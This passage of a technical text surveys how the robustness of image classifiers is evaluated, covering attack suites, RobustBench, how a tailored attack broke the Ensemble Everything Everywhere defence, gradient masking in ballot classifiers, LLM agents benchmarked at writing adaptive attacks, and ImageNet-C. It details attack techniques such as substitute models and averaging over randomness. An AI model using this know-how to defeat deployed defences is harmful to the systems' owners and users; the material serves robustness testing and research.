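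Croce and Hein chose their four attacks by judgement. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes AutoAE, a program that builds a suite automatically. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that give the largest improvement per extra step. Suppose attack A makes the model misclassify 300 images in 50 steps, and attack B does so for 160 images in 20 steps. AutoAE picks B first, because B succeeds on eight images per step and A on only six. If B also succeeds on 100 of A's 300 images, A now adds only 200 images, or four per step, and AutoAE may pick a different attack next.

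AutoAE stops adding attacks when no addition helps or when the next one would exceed a limit on the total number of steps. If the suite then contains the same attack more than once, AutoAE keeps only the run with the most steps. This greedy method tends to select attacks that break different images, but only from the candidates the tester supplies.

A suite also depends on how well its attacks are implemented. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Papers on new attacks often compare them with older ones that had less computation, so *AttackBench* gave every attack the same maximum number of forward and backward passes. It also recorded the smallest successful change that each attack found at any point, because many implementations return only the last image, which may not be the best.

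They then scored the attacks by how close they came to the best known result. For each image, they took the smallest change that any attack had found, which gave them the curve of robust accuracy against ε for an imaginary best attack. An attack's optimality compares its own curve with that one:

optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the best attack brings accuracy to zero. A is the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best attack's curve. If ρ = 0.9, ε₀ = 0.1, A = 0.045 and A* = 0.03, the optimality is (0.09 − 0.045)/(0.09 − 0.03) = 0.75. An attack that matched the best result on every image would score 1. The imaginary best attack combines only known attacks, so a new attack could lower every score.

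Cinà and colleagues found that different implementations of the same attack could give significantly different results, and they identified five programming errors in published code. An owner who gets a high robust accuracy from a widely used software library may therefore have run a faulty attack. The owner can check for this by running the same code on a public model whose robust accuracy is well established.

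### RobustBench and its warnings

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, made AutoAttack the standard test for a public leaderboard, which had over 120 evaluations by 2021. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet. The ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. The organisers run the tests themselves on weights the developers share, and mark a result as unverified if they don't have the weights.

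The leaderboard excludes three kinds of classifier:

- Classifiers whose input gradients are generally zero, for example because they round pixel values to a few levels. Gradient attacks get no direction from them, and attacks without gradients are usually weaker.
- Classifiers with random components. These may answer differently each time they see the same image, and the randomness makes the gradient noisy.
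- Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for every image before answering. Backpropagation through that calculation is very difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that such designs often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust. Attackers can overcome many of these obstacles, but they have to adapt the attack to each defence, so a fixed set of attacks cannot give comparable scores. The organisers accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard and plan to relax them if reliable standard tests appear. If an owner's classifier uses one of these designs, a high AutoAttack score is weak evidence that it is robust.

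The software warns users when a model seems to break these rules, or when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (20 images out of 10,000) after the gradient attacks have run. The model by Xiao and colleagues triggered the second warning. When the organisers ran Square Attack on it from 30 random starts instead of one, robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. Its developers had reported 52.4%. The organisers invite outside researchers to attack listed models, and the leaderboard shows both AutoAttack's figure and the lowest accuracy anyone has measured.

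The warnings can't catch every failure. AutoAttack has greatly overestimated the robustness of at least one defence that a tailored attack later broke. A single robust accuracy also doesn't show differences between classes. Croce and colleagues found that ℓ∞ robustness on CIFAR-10 was especially poor for deer.

### The cost in clean accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench tracks with ordinary classifiers. According to Bunzel, the newest RobustBench model dates from 2024. For each track, the table gives the most robust model and the average difference in clean accuracy between the robust models and ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture.

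| Track | Models | Leader, clean | Leader, robust | Average difference, matched models | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% | −7.59 points | −7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% | −3.50 points | −4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% | −17.47 points | −13.96 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% | −8.52 points | −8.52 points |

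The leaders fall further behind the best ordinary classifiers of any architecture, which score 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. These wider gaps combine the accuracy lost to adversarial training with the accuracy gained from better architectures, so the matched figures are more useful to an owner deciding whether to train a model adversarially.

The matched figures also have weaknesses. For 94 models, Bunzel found no published clean accuracy for the same architecture and used the figure for a related architecture. On CIFAR-100, only 10 of the 38 matches are exact, and those 10 give a noticeably smaller difference. All 30 ImageNet matches are exact, which makes that estimate the most reliable. About a quarter of the robust models in the ℓ∞ CIFAR-10 track also used extra training data, which probably raised their clean accuracy, so the comparison may understate how much clean accuracy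 robust models lose.

### Attacked images that mislead people

The best CIFAR-10 score comes from a slightly modified version of an earlier model. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained it on 500 million samples, most of them made by image generators. It reached a robust accuracy of 73.71%, up from the previous best of 71.07%.

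Before training it, the researchers measured how robustness changed with the size of the network, the number of training images and the quality of the synthetic images. For perfect synthetic images, they modelled the loss as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the training runs. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. Converted into accuracy, the fitted E implies a ceiling of about 90%. The fit also showed that the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of data it saw. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, was about one point more robust than that model, which had 267 million.

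The researchers estimate that getting close to the ceiling would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced AI chips. This estimate is very uncertain because it extends the fitted curve to hundreds of millions of times the computation used in their largest training run. Still, it suggests that simply training larger networks on more images will bring only small gains.

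To find out why a ceiling might exist, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, tried to classify the altered images. The people got about 64% right on average, roughly 25 points below their score on the unaltered versions. The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four answers were correct, or if one person gave the correct answer with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, because the attack had made the image look like an object of the wrong class.

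An adversarial test assumes that a small change leaves the correct label unchanged, but at 8/255 this sometimes fails for CIFAR-10's tiny pictures. Leaving out the images where it fails raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. People would average 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling, if they correctly classified every attacked image that the model got right. But nobody checked that assumption on those 7,371 images, and all three people tested belonged to the research team. The attacks were also aimed at the network rather than at people, so 90.46% does not measure human robustness.

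### Checking the leading model

In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) raised the model's score to 75.28% without retraining the model. They added a step before each activation function, the operation that a network applies to the numbers a layer computes. The step replaces any value close to its channel's mean with that mean and leaves other values unchanged. A channel is the set of activations that one filter produces, and its mean and standard deviation are measured over the training images. If a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and the step covers a quarter of a standard deviation (0.1) on either side of the mean, a value of 2.07 becomes 2 and a value of 2.15 stays the same.

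Small variations near the mean had little effect on clean accuracy, which fell from 93.68% to 93.63%, but attackers could exploit them. The same method produced the leading model in all four tracks. It blocks the gradient wherever it replaces a value, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masking may explain some of the improvement against gradient attacks.

They tested for real gains in robustness on ResNet-18, a much smaller network. With the narrower of two settings, accuracy under the gradient-free Square Attack rose from 57.37% to 60.30%. They also designed an adaptive attack that penalises changes to activations the new step would erase, so that the perturbation isn't used on them. Accuracy was 53.56% under this attack and 53.89% under ordinary 50-step PGD, compared with 51.56% for the network without the step. The adaptive attack removed only about a seventh of the apparent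 gain. When they added the step to a network without adversarial training, APGD still reduced accuracy almost to zero at a budget of 4/255, so the masking alone does not stop gradient attacks.

These results support a real but modest improvement on the small network. They are weaker evidence for the record-holding model, which leads its unmodified version by only 1.57 points. The adaptive attack's penalty also does not restore the gradients that the new step blocks. A stronger test would attack the record-holding model itself and compute gradients as if the step passed every value through unchanged. It would still use the real model to check whether each altered image causes an error.

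## A defence that passed AutoAttack and failed a tailored attack

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model, so it can miss a weakness that an adaptive attack, designed for one defence, would find. It missed one in Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence that Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan described in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) measured a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 61.8% under AutoAttack and 11.3% under their own adaptive attack, both with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

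Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 for their defence without adversarial training, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed around 90%. When they attacked a plain grey image by following the model's gradient towards a chosen class, recognisable features of that class appeared. Many robust models behave this way, so the pictures seemed to show that the gradients were informative rather than masked.

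### Noisy copies, layer votes and CrossMax

The defence first makes several copies of the input picture. It resizes each copy to a different resolution, adds random noise, returns it to the original size and adds noise again. For a 32 by 32 picture, the four resolutions might be 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side. The released code also makes random changes to position, contrast and colour. The classifier receives all the copies stacked together. Because the noise is new each time, the same picture can get different answers on different runs.

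An ordinary classifier produces its answer only at the last layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a small linear classifier to each of several layers, so that each layer produces its own logits. A rule called CrossMax then combines them:

1. Subtract each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, so that its favourite class scores 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer gives it, so that every class has a best score of 0.
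3. For each class, output the *k*-th highest score across the layers. In the released code, *k* is 3.

In the following example with two classes, an attacker has pushed the fourth of four layers hard towards "dog".

| Layer | Cat logit | Dog logit | Cat after step 1 | Dog after step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | 1 | 21 | −20 | 0 |

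Step 2 changes nothing here, since both classes already have a best score of 0. The third-highest score is 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so the answer is still "cat". Averaging the original logits would have given 4 for "cat" and 7.5 for "dog", so the one attacked layer would have changed the answer to "dog".

CrossMax also gives a gradient attack less information. In the example, the output for "dog" depends only on layer 1. Slightly raising the dog logit of layer 2 or 3 doesn't change the output, so the gradient doesn't show the attacker how to change those layers' logits. With an average, the gradient passes through every layer.

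### From 61.8% to 11.3%

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its official code. They could not test the larger models behind the highest published claims, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them. The table shows the accuracy that remained as Zhang and colleagues improved their attack. Each row from "attack a copy without CrossMax" to "further tuning" includes the changes in the rows above it.

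| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a separate one based on APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Ordinary PGD with 500 steps already did better than AutoAttack, probably because a long run averages out more of the model's randomness. Suppose the loss rises when a certain pixel gets brighter, but the random noise in each gradient is ten times as large as that effect. If the noise follows a bell curve, the gradient has the right sign only about 54% of the time, so over 500 steps the pixel moves the right way about 270 times and the wrong way about 230 times.

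The largest single improvement came from attacking a substitute. The researchers replaced CrossMax with a plain average of the layers' logits, which gave the model more useful gradients, and used this model to prepare altered images. The substitute was much easier to fool. To check whether CrossMax provided the robustness, they showed the same images to the complete defence, and its accuracy fell from 54.0% to 32.6%. The images were within the budget, but an attack on the complete defence had failed to find them.

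Averaging over randomness, or expectation over transformation (EoT), deals with the noise in the gradient directly. The attacker computes the gradient several times at the same image, each time with new random choices, and follows the average:

g = (1/K) · Σ ∇ₓL(f(x; rₖ), y), summed over k = 1 to K

Here f(x; rₖ) is the model's output for image x with the random choices rₖ, and K is the number of draws. The noise in the average is proportional to 1/√K. With 100 draws, the noise in the pixel example is only as large as the real effect, and the average has the right sign about 84% of the time instead of 54%. This step lowered accuracy to 27.5%.

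The final tuning used up to 400 steps and up to 100 draws per step, so a single image could require 40,000 gradient computations. It also replaced the cross-entropy loss with a hinge loss, which compares the correct class's logit with the highest logit among the other classes. The tuned attack reduced accuracy to 11.3%. It made the model misclassify roughly 87% of the images it had classified correctly without an attack, compared with roughly 30% for AutoAttack.

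The separate attack, based on APGD, reached a similar result, leaving 13.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 steps. It also used the substitute and 100 draws, and it began with a perturbation limit of three times the budget. The limit fell to twice the budget after 30% of the steps and equalled the budget for the last 40%. The larger limit at the start helps the search find a promising direction, and the final image still stays within the budget.

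These figures come from only 100 test images per dataset. Because the model is random, the researchers repeated each test ten times and also attacked images it had first misclassified, since it might get them right on another run. Repeating the tests doesn't remove the uncertainty from the choice of images, which is about six percentage points either way for a result near 11%. The exact final figure is therefore uncertain, but sampling error is far too small to explain a drop of 50 points.

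### Two tests that would have raised the alarm

Before building their attack, Zhang and colleagues applied two existing tests for gradient masking, and the original evaluation did badly on both.

One test is to plot the loss around an image. The tester chooses a direction that leads to a known adversarial image and a second, random direction at right angles to it. The tester then moves the image by different amounts along both directions and plots the loss at each point as a surface. For this defence, the surface was covered in sharp spikes, where a search that follows the local slope soon gets stuck. When the researchers held the defence's random choices fixed, the surface became much smoother, though one substantial dip remained. This showed that randomness caused most of the spikes. Averaging over many random draws also made the overall shape smoother, but small spikes remained.

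This may explain why the recognisable pictures were misleading. An attacker who can change the image without limit can follow the broad shape of the surface, but one limited to changes of 8/255 has to get past the small spikes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that interpretable gradients do not show that a model is robust, although robust models often have them. ME-Net, whose accuracy fell as attacks took more steps, was an earlier example of a defence with interpretable gradients and little robustness.

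The other test checks the attack on a model that is certain to be vulnerable. Zimmermann, Brendel, Tramèr and Carlini proposed it in 2022 in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. The tester keeps the defended model but replaces its last layer with a new one that has two arbitrary classes, trained so that every test image has another image within the budget that the model puts in the other class. The tester then runs the original attack on this modified model. Because an adversarial image always exists, any failure to find one is due to the attack.

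In this test, the attack from the original evaluation found only 60% of the planted adversarial images, so it could have missed many on the real defence too. A perfect score would have been weaker evidence, because the planted images may be easier to find than real ones. The owner needs white-box access for the test because it involves retraining the model, though only its last layer.

### An error in the attack itself

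The first version of the re-test, from November 2024, reported that the defence had almost no robustness. Fort couldn't reproduce the result and traced the discrepancy to the attack code, which allowed much larger changes than the budget permitted. He described the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025).

The attack ran PGD in several rounds, each starting from the previous round's result. The code limited every pixel to 8 brightness steps from the round's starting image, but it should have measured from the original photograph. A pixel with a brightness of 100 could therefore rise to 108 in the first round, 116 in the second and 180 by the tenth. When Fort reran the code, the largest change was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two and about 30.5/255 after four. The default of 20 rounds would allow up to 160/255.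 Zhang and colleagues describe the changes as ten times too large, and Fort shows one image with a plainly visible change of 83/255.

The evaluators acknowledged the mistake within days, corrected the attack and published new results with a second group, which had tested the defence independently. The table above shows the corrected figures. For the new PGD attack, they saved the altered images to disk and wrote a separate script that only evaluated those images against the original defence and data. Like the MNIST challenge's check on submitted images, such a script doesn't depend on how the attack tracks its budget.

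Successful attacks need checking too, because an altered image that fools the model proves a weakness only if it stays within the threat model. This error made the defence look weaker than it was, unlike the programming errors that Cinà and colleagues found, which can make a model look more robust than it is.

Fort accepts that the defence is partly vulnerable but disputes how weak it is. He attacked a stronger version than the public demonstration, one that used all 54 layers of its network, and measured a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues measured 13.6% on the public version, so the results do not conflict. Fort gives few details of his attack, and a more heavily tuned one might lower his figure. Even 20% is well below the 48% that the original evaluation suggested.

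He also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures, because they change what a person sees. At a lecture, he showed the audience an altered image of a house that the model classified as a road, and one of the sea that it classified as a mountain. Given a short list of classes, most people agreed with the model. But two selected images and a limited choice of answers cannot show how common such cases are. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that some attacked CIFAR-10 images misled people. Zhang and colleagues found recognisable changes in only some of their own altered images.

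### Ballot classifiers that hid their gradients without any defence

Gradient masking can also occur in a model whose developers never tried to defend it. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of classifier to decide whether a small picture of a ballot bubble shows a mark or a blank. As far as the researchers know, no voting machine uses any of these models. The team trained some copies only on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, and others also on over 400,000 artificial borderline marks.

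The researchers attacked each model with increasing budgets, up to 255/255. At that budget an attacker can give every pixel any value, so accuracy should be 0%. A ResNet-20 trained with the borderline marks still classified 16.6% of the images correctly under PGD and 64.4% under APGD. The table gives its accuracy on 1,000 images that it had classified correctly before the attack.

| Budget | PGD, cross-entropy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, repaired loss |
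|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 16.6% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 16.6% | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 16.6% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 16.6% | 64.4% | 0% |

A second warning sign is that measured accuracy under APGD rose from 16.8% at a budget of 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so accuracy under the worst allowed change cannot rise with the budget. The attack at 16/255 therefore missed errors that it had found at 4/255.

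Mahmood and colleagues traced the problem to rounding. For one marked bubble, the network's logits were about 49.2 for "mark" and −48.6 for "blank". Softmax should give "blank" a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but 32-bit arithmetic keeps full precision only down to about 10⁻³⁸, and the computer rounded the probability to zero. The probability of "mark", the correct class, became exactly 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss became zero. A similar-looking mark with logits of about 18.5 and −18.1 still had a usable gradient.

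On the ResNet-20 trained only with clear bubbles, the gradient was zero at the first step for all 1,000 clear bubbles in the test. On the linear model, it was zero for none of them. A random starting point can help, but the gradient may still vanish at a later step.

AutoAttack's DLR loss avoids this problem but needs more than two classes, so Mahmood and colleagues kept only the numerator of its formula, the wrong logit minus the correct one. APGD with this loss reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-20 in the table to zero at every budget tested, and that of all the other models to zero at 255/255.

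A zero gradient did not always hide a weakness at small budgets. The ResNet-20 trained only with clear bubbles appeared 100% accurate at every budget when attacked using cross-entropy loss. Under the repaired loss, it still scored 100% at 8/255 and 92.1% at 32/255, and fell to zero only at 255/255. But models trained this way classified fewer than 80% of images correctly on a test set that included borderline marks, so they would be poor at counting real ballots.

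The researchers believe that all earlier cases of gradient masking came from defences. The PDF detectors that Biggio and colleagues attacked in 2013 are arguably an earlier case without a defence, because the flat output of ordinary neural networks also stopped a gradient search there. Either way, an owner can't assume that gradients are reliable just because the model has no added defence.

The researchers then printed altered pictures of blank bubbles, scanned them and classified the scans using the models trained with borderline marks. At a budget of 16/255, where they judged the changes imperceptible on paper, all six models had 0% accuracy on the digital images. After printing and scanning, accuracy was still 0% for the linear model, but it was 13.6% for CaiT and 84.4% for Twins, both vision transformers, 96.2% for ResNet-20, and 100% for a small convolutional network and VGG-16.

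Printing and scanning therefore made the attacks much less effective, but the size of the reduction varied widely between models. Digital results didn't predict which models would stay accurate on paper. In digital form, Twins and ResNet-20 had already fallen to zero accuracy at 8/255, while CaiT was still completely accurate. The attacks didn't account for the printing and scanning or for a filter that cleaned the scanned images, so the accuracies on paper are upper bounds, and an attack that included those steps might lower them. How much error is acceptable depends on the use. Mahmood and colleagues point out that misreading even 5% of attacked bubbles could matter in a close election.

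### Earlier breaks and newer defences

Researchers had known about most of these problems for years. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed how defences could hide their gradients and how attackers could recover useful ones. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published advice on testing defences, including the unlimited-budget check that the ballot models failed. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry broke thirteen defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and argued that careful use of known methods was now enough to break a defence. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), Pintor and colleagues added automatic checks for problems such as missing gradients or a search that stops too early.

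Zhang and colleagues broke Ensemble Everything Everywhere using only existing techniques, which supports the 2020 argument. They blame the way developers test their own defences, and say developers should try every plausible attack before claiming robustness.

Some recent papers report checks for masking. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests whether attacks on its defence become more effective with more steps and with a larger budget, and whether the query-only Square Attack does worse than the gradient attacks. The ballot classifier in the table above would have failed the budget check. Passing all these checks is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a better attack that uses a substitute component.

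Random defences remain difficult to test. One popular kind, diffusion purification, adds noise to an image and then uses an image generator to remove it, hopefully along with the attacker's changes. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies that found AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of such defences, and instead uses PGD with 200 steps and 20 random draws per step. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which proposes a different random defence, relies mainly on a version of AutoAttack for random models, also with 20 draws. Whether 20 is enough depends on the defence. On Ensemble Everything Everywhere, Zhang and colleagues found that using too few draws made the attack much weaker, but that using more than 100 brought no consistent improvement.

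The same pattern appears outside image classification. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested ways of cleaning the pictures of web pages that AI agents look at, including simple JPEG compression. The way JPEG compression discards detail leaves no useful gradient, so the adaptive attack approximated the compression when computing gradients, a method known as BPDA. The agents' accuracy was 40.0% against attackers who didn't know about the compression and 8.3% against attackers who did. Adding random noise to the pages gave a similar accuracy of 39.6%, which fell to 12.1% when the attackers averaged over two draws of the noise per step. The samples were small, so the 40.0% and 39.6% figures each have a margin of error of roughly ten points.

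### Language models as attackers

An adaptive attack takes expert work, and few owners have a specialist who can spend weeks on one model. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents, programs in which a large language model reads files, writes and runs code, and chooses the next step, could carry out such attacks. The best combination of agents broke 87% of textbook-style defences but only 37% of defences taken from real research code.

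An earlier version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), describes the benchmark, which has two sets of defences. The textbook-style set has 24 defences from a course on robustness testing, rewritten to be easy to analyse. The other set has 51 implementations from 46 research papers. The researchers started with 211 papers that offered a defence and its code, but most of the programs still would not run after a few hours of work on each.

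For each defence, the agent gets the source code, a working version of the model, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its clean accuracy. For Ensemble Everything Everywhere on CIFAR-10, that threshold is about 44%. By this rule, AutoAttack did not break the defence, but the attack that used the copy without CrossMax did.

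The researchers divided the work into four tasks to see where the agents got stuck. The agent had to run the model on an image, make the model differentiable so that gradients could pass through every step, carry out a one-step attack, and extend that attack to many steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best single model on the real defences at that last stage, completed the first task for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. In one failure, the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with a made-up one, the sum of the pixels, which ran without errors but gave the attack no useful direction. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have.

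Results on the textbook-style defences were a poor guide to results on real ones. In the final version, Claude Opus 4 succeeded on 79% of the textbook set and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 75%. On the real defences, Opus 4 succeeded on 30% and Sonnet 3.5 on only 13%. The models might have seen published breaks of some of the defences in training, although in earlier tests, giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not help much.

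The final scores date from July 2025, and newer models may do considerably better. Such an agent is most useful to an owner when it succeeds, because a second program can check the altered images it returns. If it fails, the defence may still be weak, since the cause may be an old software library or a gradient the agent could not repair.

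## ImageNet-C and tests with corrupted images

The tests described so far search for a small change chosen to fool one particular model. Corruptions such as fog, camera shake or heavy file compression can change a picture far more. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, which tests classifiers on corrupted copies of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The benchmark has 15 corruptions in four families:

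- Noise: Gaussian noise, which appears in poor light; shot noise, which comes from random variation in the light itself; and impulse noise, which bit errors can cause.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

A program applies each of the 15 corruptions at five severities, which makes 75 versions of every image and 3.75 million images in total. Where possible, the effect also varies between images, so the fog pattern, for example, is different in each one.

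Unlike a norm-bounded attack, which looks for the worst case, ImageNet-C estimates an average:

corruption robustness = E over c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

Here f is the classifier, c is a corruption drawn according to how often it occurs in practice, and y is the correct class of image x. Those frequencies differ between products, so the benchmark weights all 15 corruptions equally.

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to test models on corruptions that were not in their training data. They discouraged training on the 15 test corruptions, asked researchers who did so to disclose it, and supplied four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning a model before the test.

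### Corruption error and what it hides

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each model with AlexNet, a network from 2012. The corruption error (CE) for corruption c is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

where E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates at the five severities and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

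The relative corruption error first subtracts each model's error rate on clean images, so that it measures how much a model gets worse:

relative CE = Σ (Eₛ − E_clean) / Σ (Aₛ − A_clean), summed over the five severities

Suppose a model's error rates at the five severities of fog are 30, 40, 50, 65 and 80%, and AlexNet's are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95%. The sums are 265 and 395, so the model's corruption error is 265/395, or 67%. If the clean error rates are 24% for the model and 43% for AlexNet, fog adds a total of 265 − 5 × 24 = 145 points to the model's error rates and 395 − 5 × 43 = 180 points to AlexNet's. The model's relative corruption error is 145/180, or 81%.

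A corruption error of 67% is easily mistaken for an error rate, but the model in the example is wrong on 53% of the foggy images on average. A second model that was wrong on 53% of them at every severity would also score 67%, although it would be far worse than the first in light fog. Averaging over corruptions hides further differences. ResNet-50, a standard network, has an mCE of 76.7%, but its corruption errors range from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass.

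A bad model can get a good relative corruption error. A classifier with 60% errors on clean images and 65% at each of the five severities of fog would lose 25 points in total, giving a relative corruption error of 14%. It would look much more robust than the model in the example, even though it makes more mistakes on clean images and on foggy images overall. To interpret either summary, an owner needs the clean error rate and the error rate for each corruption at each severity.

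### The first results

The table gives some of the results from 2019, when all of these networks had trained only on clean ImageNet pictures.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

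ResNet-50 made far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its accuracy fell slightly more when corruption was added. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 came from better accuracy on clean images. DenseNet-121 was an exception: it was less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but had a lower mean corruption error (mCE). Larger versions of the same design also did better on corrupted images.

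A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, tests whether a model's predictions are stable. It turns each image into a sequence of more than 30 frames that differ very slightly, for example by sliding the image one pixel at a time, and counts how often the prediction changes. When the image gradually changed size, a ResNet-18's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. Because this test compares predictions with each other, an owner can run it on unlabelled images.

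### Correcting the statistics inside the model

An owner with white-box access can also examine why accuracy falls on corrupted images. One common cause is batch normalisation. A batch-normalisation layer subtracts each channel's mean from its activations and divides by the channel's standard deviation, which keeps the inputs to later layers in a consistent range. After training, the layer uses a stored mean and standard deviation from the training images. Fog or noise shifts the activations, so the stored values no longer match their actual mean and standard deviation.

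Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, replaced the stored statistics with ones computed from the corrupted images. This needs no labels and leaves the learned weights as they are. With only a few images, the new estimates are unreliable, so the researchers blended them with the old ones:

new mean = (N · μₛ + n · μₜ) / (N + n)

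μₛ is the stored mean, μₜ is the mean over n corrupted images, and N sets how much weight the stored mean gets. If the stored mean is 2, eight foggy images have a mean of 5, and N is 16, the layer uses a mean of (16 × 2 + 8 × 5)/(16 + 8) = 3. It combines the variances in the same way.

With its original statistics, ResNet-50 classified 39.2% of the ImageNet-C images correctly. Recomputing the statistics from all 50,000 images with the same corruption and severity raised accuracy to 50.7% and lowered the mCE from 76.7% to 62.2%. Blended statistics from eight images at a time gave an mCE of 65.0%, and a single image gave 71.4%. All 25 network designs tested improved, typically by about ten points. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently reports a similar benefit.

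The size of the improvement helps an owner diagnose the failure. If new statistics restore much of the accuracy, the features the model uses must have survived the corruption. If they don't, the problem is more likely to be in the features themselves. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because ResNet-50 fails on them, the error rate stayed above 99% even with new statistics.

The shift in the statistics can also warn of a fall in accuracy before anyone has labelled the new images. For one channel, Schneider and colleagues measured the shift with the Wasserstein distance, which under their simplifying assumptions is

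W = √( (μₛ − μₜ)² + (σₛ − σₜ)² )

where σ is the standard deviation. If the mean moves from 2.0 to 2.3 and the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.1, the distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The researchers averaged a normalised version over the network's layers and fitted a straight line between distance and accuracy. Predictions were typically within 1 to 2 percentage points when the line came from the same corruption, but 5 to 15 points off when it came from another corruption in the same family.

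Re-estimation works only if the images share a corruption, as pictures from one dirty camera would. When the researchers shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, the error rate fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%. The benefit also disappeared for networks that were first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, and the largest of these got slightly worse. Most vision transformers use a kind of normalisation that stores no statistics, so their owners cannot use the method in this form.

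### Finding the filters that survive corruption

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, looked at individual filters in a ResNet-18. For each filter they divided the change in its output by the change in the image:

sensitivity = ‖z − z′‖ / ‖x − x′‖

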